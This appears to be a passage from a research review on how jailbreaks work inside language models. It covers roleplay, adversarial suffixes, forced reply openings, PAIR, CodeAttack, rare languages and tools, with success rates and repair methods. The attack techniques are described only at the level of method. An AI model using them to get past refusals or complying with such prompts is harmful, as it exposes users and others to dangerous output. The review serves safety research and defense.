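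This is the best support for the refusal-only account of a prompt attack, because an odd template affects both requests in a pair equally. But it doesn't fully answer the objection about wording. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request, and the two requests in a pair have to differ in the words that state the harmful goal, so those words alone could explain some of the surviving difference. They also counted a refusal as overcome whenever the model stopped refusing, even if its answer wasn't harmful, so some of these cases may not be successful jailbreaks in the usual sense.

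### Three attacks at two points in time

*HARC* makes a similar comparison for three other attacks and extends it to the model's reply. DAN asks the model to play a character that supposedly has no restrictions. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the target complies. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The researchers measured how far the model's activations for successful prompts extended along the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions overlap least.

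| Attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN prompts left the traces expected of refusal removal, consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found for templates in the Llama models. CodeAttack prompts looked much like harmless requests in both respects, as expected if the model didn't recognize the harm. PAIR and persuasion reword the request, and both can lower the measured harmfulness.

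PAIR does not fit the table of four combinations, though. Its prompts had low harmfulness scores and high refusal scores, which should mean that the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, yet these were successful jailbreaks. The refusal signal may have been too weak to stop the reply. The high refusal scores may also be partly an artifact of how the refusal direction was found. *HARC* suggests that PAIR's rewriting makes harmful requests resemble educational questions or questions about safety. The refusal direction came from comparing harmful requests with ordinary conversation, so questions about a sensitive subject might score high on it even when the model is ready to answer them.

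The results carry over only partly to Qwen2.5-7B. CodeAttack again looked harmless at the prompt. DAN and PAIR were moderate to high on both directions, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. But the paper's layer-by-layer analysis describes PAIR's harmfulness as negative in both models, which is hard to reconcile with a moderate to high value, so PAIR's place in the comparison is uncertain, at least for Qwen.

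### What does it mean if recognition returns late?

The harm signals that were missing at the prompt appeared as the models wrote their replies. *HARC* concludes that a model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even when it didn't recognize the request as harmful.

To get examples of harmful replies to plain requests, the researchers deleted the refusal direction and let the model answer. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of these replies and subtracted the same average for harmless replies. They used the difference as the direction for harmfulness during a reply. If the activations during a reply to a DAN or PAIR prompt lie far along this direction, they resemble those of a model answering a harmful request with its refusals removed.

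But this signal appears after the model has written part of its answer, and it may reflect only that the text so far is harmful, since each new token's activations depend on the words before it. A similar signal would probably appear if the model were only reading a harmful passage. The signal still counts as recognition of harm in the reply, in the sense used here, because it distinguishes harmful from harmless text. But it can't show that the model had recognized the request as harmful when it began to answer.

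Whether such a jailbreak "defeated recognition" therefore depends on whether we mean when the model reads the prompt or later, as it writes the reply. With PAIR on Llama, the model seems not to recognize the harm when it reads the prompt, which could explain why it starts to comply. Once it has written enough to recognize the harm, it keeps going anyway, much like a model whose refusals have been removed. *HARC* reports that refusal signals also return, but too late to change the course of the reply.

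The signal's return was much weaker for CodeAttack, and its strength is uncertain. In the paper's main results, CodeAttack's replies fall in a separate region between harmless and harmful ones, but according to its discussion of limitations, models treat the attack as fully harmless both at the prompt and during the reply. The measurements may also overstate the return in general, because the researchers plotted each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked.

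*HARC* also proposes a defense that trains a model to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both at the prompt and during the reply. The defense is an indirect test of which attacks leave some harm signal that can trigger refusal, because it should help most against those attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR and from 65.5% to 1.0% for a persuasion attack, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for CodeAttack.

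The contrast is consistent with CodeAttack hiding harm more thoroughly than the other attacks. But ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered PAIR's success rate to 4.7% and persuasion's to 3.7%, so those two attacks can fail without a special link between the directions. Preference training cut CodeAttack's success rate to 15.7%, so a model can learn to decline at least some of these prompts. The preference-trained model may have done so mostly by refusing more of everything, since it also refused 48.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 10.9%.

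### Are the answers as good?

A jailbreak can leave traces in the accuracy of a model's answers as well as in its activations. Deleting the refusal direction usually leaves a model's general abilities almost unchanged, so a prompt that works the same way might be expected to do the same. The accuracy of harmful answers is hard to grade because graders need expertise and usually have no answer key. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse these questions, then used eight attacks to make the models answer.

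They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy includes only questions the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. A tax of 91%, the highest on that set, means it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered after the jailbreak.

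That tax came from PAIR, which can lose information needed to answer the question when it rewrites the prompt, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version in which they told the rewriting model to change only the text around the question. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model complying, largely preserved accuracy. Telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy, so the losses don't come from the refusal training or from overcoming it in itself. Attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

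The losses were smaller in a more realistic test. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to be about topics that Claude 3.5 Haiku ordinarily refused to discuss, such as bombs or drug trafficking. To allow for the strange wording, they compared the results with those for problems about unicorns and magic potions. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

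Fine-tuning also largely preserved accuracy, so in this study changing the weights gave more accurate answers than changing the prompt. That result may not extend to harmful fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary questions with accurate answers in the subjects the models had learned to refuse, which taught them to do well on the kind of question in the test. Harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to comply and may not teach it anything useful about the subject.

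Kabir and Tiganj provide a fairer measure of how much ability models lose from harmful fine-tuning. The table gives average scores over five tests of science knowledge and everyday reasoning.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 68.8 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 59.3 | 69.2 |
| Harmful reinforcement learning | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 56.5 | 50.6 |

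Llama lost about a quarter of its original score after harmful fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues also found that Llama 2 answered ordinary questions much worse after training on 100 harmful examples. A fine-tuned model can therefore lose more ability than a model under a mild prompt attack. This loss could help explain why the fine-tuned Llama judged harmful requests so badly, though Qwen's judgments collapsed with a much smaller loss of ability.

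The jailbreak tax shows that some successful prompts affect much more than refusal, but not whether the model recognized harm. Most of the questions in *The Jailbreak Tax* were harmless, and an attack can lower accuracy by distracting the model or obscuring the question. PAIR had the largest tax and, in *HARC*, lowered the measured harmfulness of requests to Llama. Rewriting might cause both effects by making a request harder to interpret, but no one has measured harm recognition and accuracy on the same prompts.

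Newer models can lose little accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at the greatest length. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger models did not lose less accuracy.

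The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the text in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, which lowers the measured loss. Losses were larger on questions that require reasoning than on those that mainly require recall, at 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least. But Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in losses on harder mathematics problems.

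If capable models lose so little performance under attack, answer quality will become a poor way to tell a jailbroken model from one whose refusals have been removed, because a good answer could come from either. A bad answer could still point to a disruptive prompt.

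## Where does the path from harm recognition to refusal break under each kind of jailbreak?

For a model to refuse a harmful request, information about the harm has to pass from the request's tokens, through the template tokens, to the first words of the reply. Persuasion, PAIR and CodeAttack can lower the measured harm signal at the request's tokens, so they may break this path at its start. Adversarial suffixes, forced reply openings, roleplay, low-resource languages and tool use don't hide the meaning of the request.

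The place where a jailbreak puts its words limits which activations it can change.

| Kind of jailbreak | Where the change is | First activations it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | After the request | Those at the suffix |
| Forced reply opening | At the start of the reply | Those at the reply |
| Roleplay | Around the request | Those at the request |
| Low-resource language | In the request itself | Those at the request |
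| Tool use | In the instructions around the request | Those at the request |

A suffix or a forced opening can't change the activations on the request, because those don't depend on later text. Harm therefore stays as readable there as it was without the attack. For the other three kinds of jailbreak, we have to measure whether harm is still readable.

### Adversarial suffixes

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search, on the small chat model Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.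 The effect therefore depends on which string follows the request.

They then looked at the eight attention heads that normally add the most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer's attention part, and each weights earlier tokens differently. These eight usually attend to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was present, their attention moved to the suffix and they added much less along the refusal direction.

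A simplified head shows how this could stop a refusal without changing anything at the request. What a head adds along the refusal direction is

contribution = sum over earlier tokens of (attention to the token × what the token supplies along the direction)

Suppose the request's tokens supply 5 and all other tokens supply 0. If the head gives 80% of its attention to the request, it contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the end of the prompt. If the suffix draws attention away and leaves the request only 10%, the contribution falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, even though the request's tokens still supply 5.

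Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with that of Zou and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Representation Engineering* that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if suffixes suppress the direction that controls refusal, which Arditi and colleagues studied, but not the direction for harmfulness that Zou and colleagues studied. The high detection rates that Zhao and colleagues found for suffix jailbreaks support this reading.

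Kwon is less sure that harm stays readable, and lists suffixes among the attacks that weaken or displace the harm signal. He cites a preprint by Doda (2026) in which probes at the final token of the prompt missed many jailbreaks because the evidence of harm lay at earlier tokens. Diverted attention would have this effect, so a probe might find the harm at the request's tokens and miss it a few tokens later.

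An adversarial suffix has a similar effect to deleting the refusal direction, because the activations just before the reply lose most of their component along that direction. But deleting the direction only stops the attention heads from writing along it, and they can still attend to the request. A suffix makes the heads attend less to the request, so they may also pass on less of the other information about it.

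The evidence also comes from only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues call it preliminary. They measured the shift in attention but did not intervene on it. To test whether the shift causes the compliance, one could force the eight heads to attend to the request again and check whether refusals return.

### Forced reply openings

Kwon tested the prefill attack, which forces a reply to begin with words of agreement, on requests from AdvBench.

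| Model | Refused without the attack | Refused with a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

He counted refusals by matching phrases, which could misclassify a muddled answer as compliance. So he also examined 50 replies from the smallest Qwen model. Of the 48 that weren't refusals, 45 contained substantive harmful content.

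A forced opening can't change the harm reading at the prompt, and it worked on Qwen2.5-1.5B even for requests that the model had clearly registered as harmful. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 to harmful requests that it refused without the attack, and 0.055 to harmless ones.

The harm reading still has some influence when the opening is less committal. With such an opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the rest. A randomly chosen request that it refused had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen one it complied with 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Kwon concludes that a full-strength opening overpowers the harm signal, though 70 requests is a small sample.

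To find where the attack acts, he added the harm direction to different parts of the reply. Adding it to the first half of a short window, which held the forced words and about seven tokens after them, restored 42% of refusals. Adding it to the whole window restored 41%, while adding it to the second half at double strength restored only 6%. Adding it only to the model's own words restored at most 3%, so whether the model refuses seems to be decided at the forced words.

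A single harm direction only partly restores refusals. Kwon restored more by using the whole difference between the model's average activations early in a refusal and early in a compliant reply. Adding this difference to the first half of new replies raised refusals from almost none to 74%, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The result was similar on Phi-3-mini.

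These edits show that the model can still refuse after a forced opening, but not why it doesn't. The attack might suppress the refusal mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the given text. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon stopped the early tokens of the reply from attending to the forced words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Removing an equal amount of attention to other tokens had almost no effect.

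Kwon then did the same with the base version, which has no safety training and so no refusal mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and from 68% to 30% in the 7-billion-parameter base model. A forced opening therefore works mostly because models tend to continue a text as it began, which fits the first-tokens hypothesis. Safety training adds a smaller effect. When Kwon weakened the opening's influence, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

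Harmful fine-tuning is the closer comparison to a forced opening, because both get the model past the first words of its response and leave it to continue. But after fine-tuning, the model produces the agreeable opening itself on every request. A forced opening doesn't change the weights, and the same model refuses the next request that comes without one.

Forcing the first words of the response is less similar to deleting the refusal direction. The refusal score is also measured before those words, at the last token of the template, so it must stay as high as in an ordinary refusal. The model can comply even when the harmfulness and refusal scores are both high at the prompt, because the path breaks after the last point where either score is measured.

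### Roleplay

A roleplay prompt places some text before the request, so it could change how the model represents the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with their matched pairs of requests and four roleplay prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. With the roleplay prompts, average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and the collection of requests.

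As the previous section described, when a roleplay jailbreak succeeds, the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrinks at the start of the reply. The table shows the share of this difference that remained in the late layers of three models.

| Outcome under roleplay | Surviving at the request | Surviving where the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal stopped | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
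| Refusal kept | Not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

Under roleplay, most of the loss happens between the request and the start of the reply, so roleplay seems to break the path from harm recognition to refusal earlier than a forced opening does.

A flaw in the design could have produced part of this, because the plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models came with a short system prompt that the roleplay versions lacked. But Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 surviving at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply, so the missing system prompt can't fully explain it.

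To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the lost difference back at the tokens that introduce the reply. In the best settings, the models again refused every request. But they tested the edit on the same requests they used to compute it, so the 100% refusal rate may overstate how well the method works.

A later test on Llama-3.1-8B used requests that had not been used to choose the edit. The roleplay prompt had a scenario and closing instructions about how to answer. The researchers recorded the outputs of three attention heads in one layer without the scenario, then inserted those outputs into the run with the full prompt. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Random groups of heads didn't have this effect. The prompt stayed the same, so the change inside the model must have caused the drop. Chowdhury and colleagues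 leave open whether the heads work through the weakened difference in the table.

The heads' function is also unclear. Moving their outputs between a prompt to carry out an activity and a prompt to analyze it changed how often the model gave harmful answers, but so did moving them between two differently worded prompts to analyze. The effect therefore doesn't establish that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analyzing it.

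No single part of a roleplay prompt accounts for its effect. Averaged over three models, plain requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only a character raised this to 17.7%, only a scenario to 19.3%, and only closing instructions to 26.4%. The scenario and instructions together raised it to 65.8%, and all three parts raised it to 80.2%.

Of the five kinds of jailbreak, roleplay looks the most like deleting the refusal direction, since harm stays readable at the request and the signal before the reply is weak. But roleplay does more than remove refusal, because it also changes the answers to harmless requests, which the deletion mostly doesn't, and pulls some of them toward harm. When Llama received harmless requests in the prompt with a scenario and instructions, only 14.3% of its answers were useful, 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and the automatic judge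 classified 31.4% as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that some of the judge's classifications may be wrong.

Repairing the path can also make models refuse more harmless requests. Another edit, which moved the activations toward their average for prompts without the scenario, raised these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

### Low-resource languages

Translating a harmful request into a language that is rare in training data can be enough to get an answer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same kinds of request in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages (including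 English and Chinese), 78.9% in a middle group, and 43.9% in six rare ones (such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba). They refused an average of only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rare languages, so they hadn't just become erratic.

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models still detected the harm by computing a harm direction from the common languages only and using it to rank requests in the others. In most languages, including several where the model rarely refused, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

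But the scores were lower in the rare languages, so fewer harmful requests may reach the level at which a model refuses. Suppose that level is 5, and that in Khmer a harmful request scores 3 and a harmless one −2. Adding 2.5 to both scores gives 5.5 and 0.5, so the model now refuses the harmful request and still answers the harmless one.

Aziz and colleagues similarly added the harm direction at increasing strengths. Refusals returned in many of the rare languages, but they peaked at a higher strength than in common languages. We would expect this if the signal is present but too weak.

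A repair based on this finding uses a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, to decide whether to add the direction or delete it. With this repair, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in the rare languages and 12.7% of harmless ones.

Among the requests that the repaired models still answered, the path broke in different places in different models. In Gemma, 93.7% of these failures happened because the classifier had labeled the request harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% happened after the classifier had labeled the request harmful and the direction had been added, so a stronger harm signal wasn't enough. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two kinds.

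In some languages, recognition itself may be poor. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely distinguished the two. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, though its text claims only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures.

Another weakness of the measurement is that Aziz and colleagues' harm direction may be closer to what this report calls a refusal direction. They compute it at the final token, the same way Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction, and deleting it removes most refusals. The shifted scores could reflect a weak tendency to refuse as much as weak recognition of harm.

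*Decided Upstream, Written Late* avoids some of this ambiguity because it takes the two directions from different positions. It studies Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that handles English and Indian languages and reasons in writing before it answers. In the middle layers, the harm direction is almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages tested. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is wider in English (37.4) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25), which again suggests a weaker signal in those languages.

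At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but by layer 18, the last, at most two were. The paper suggests this divergence may explain the gap in refusals, but doesn't test that directly.

The harm direction fades before the output when it is added once in the middle of the network, but adding it again for every token the model wrote restored refusal. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction restored refusal on about 13% of the harmful requests. In this model, harm information seems to affect the decision to refuse throughout the written reasoning, not only at the start of the reply.

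Attention in the last layer works against refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered before, with little loss of fluency. Amplifying the parts that produce the refusal damaged the text much more.

This pattern resembles the one after harmful fine-tuning, where the old probe still ranked requests well but its cutoff no longer worked. The causes differ, though, because nobody has removed anything from these models, and they still refuse the same request in English. The pattern is less like the one after deleting the refusal direction, since pushing along the harm direction brings back many of the refusals.

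### Tool use

Developers increasingly let models call tools, which are functions that do things like search a database or send an email. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a test set for models that act on a user's behalf. The table shows how often each model refused in ordinary conversation, when it could see the tools but was told to answer in words, and when it was told to use them.

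| Model | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

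Every model refused less when it was shown the tools, even before anyone told it to act. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but offered no tools made no consistent difference.

Harm was still readable in tool requests, where a direction computed from conversations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The harm directions for conversations and tool requests differed, however, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.71. Rodríguez and colleagues also found neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, switching off those neurons weakened the harm signal more in their own setting than switching off the other setting's neurons did.

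Tools seem to raise the harm reading at which the models start to refuse, whereas rare languages lower the reading itself. In conversation, the models refused nearly all requests, even those with low readings. With tools, they mostly complied with requests below a certain reading and mostly refused those above it. For the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation.

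That conclusion depends on the readings meaning the same thing in both settings, and the low similarity between the directions gives some reason to doubt that they do. Rodríguez and colleagues also took their readings just before the first word of the reply, where activations mainly reflect the coming refusal. In the models where they could compute both directions, the two were closely aligned. Reading harm at the request's own tokens would be a cleaner test. The researchers also judged compliance differently in the two settings, checking for calls to the relevant tools in one and using a judge model in the other.

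Refusals with tools were also easier to break than refusals in conversation. For requests that a model refused in both settings, an automated search for an adversarial string broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% of those in conversation within 40 steps. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 100% and 0%. The Gemma models were more resistant, with 20% to 25% of refusals broken with tools and none in conversation. When refusal directions were deleted by degrees, refusals with tools also failed at weaker settings.

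Tool use thus weakens a model's refusals without removing them. The model still declines the requests it reads as most harmful, whereas a model with its refusal direction deleted should comply however harmful the request. Like a model fine-tuned to comply, it keeps the harm signal but refuses only when that signal is stronger, even though no one has trained it to comply. Rodríguez and colleagues can't say which stage of training produces the difference.

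### How much is known about larger models?

The evidence on suffixes comes from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. The evidence on forced openings covers models with up to 14 billion, and the attack was weaker on the two largest models than on the smaller ones. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting attention to the forced words no longer clearly restored refusals, although it still reduced harmful content. At that size, the finding that the attack relies on ordinary text continuation is therefore better supported than the finding that cutting this attention restores refusal.

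Roleplay was less effective on a larger model, but the pattern was similar. When Chowdhury and colleagues tried one of their prompts on Llama-3.1-70B, harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. Where the jailbreak worked, 0.74 of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply. They didn't try to restore refusals in this model, so they have no causal test at this size. Letting Qwen3-14B reason in writing before it answered didn't protect it much, since it still gave harmful answers to about 90% of the requests.

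In the tool study, the larger of the two Llama models lost far fewer refusals, which suggests that size helps, but the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs suggest the opposite. Changing the language of a request also weakens refusal in models somewhat larger than the three that Aziz and colleagues tested. According to *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

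Rodríguez and colleagues cite a study by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) in which frontier models, the most capable available, also refused much less when they could act through tools, so the drop in refusals is not confined to small open models. Outside researchers can usually observe only the behavior of the largest commercial models. Testing whether these models still register the harm when they comply would require examining their activations, which only their developers can do.
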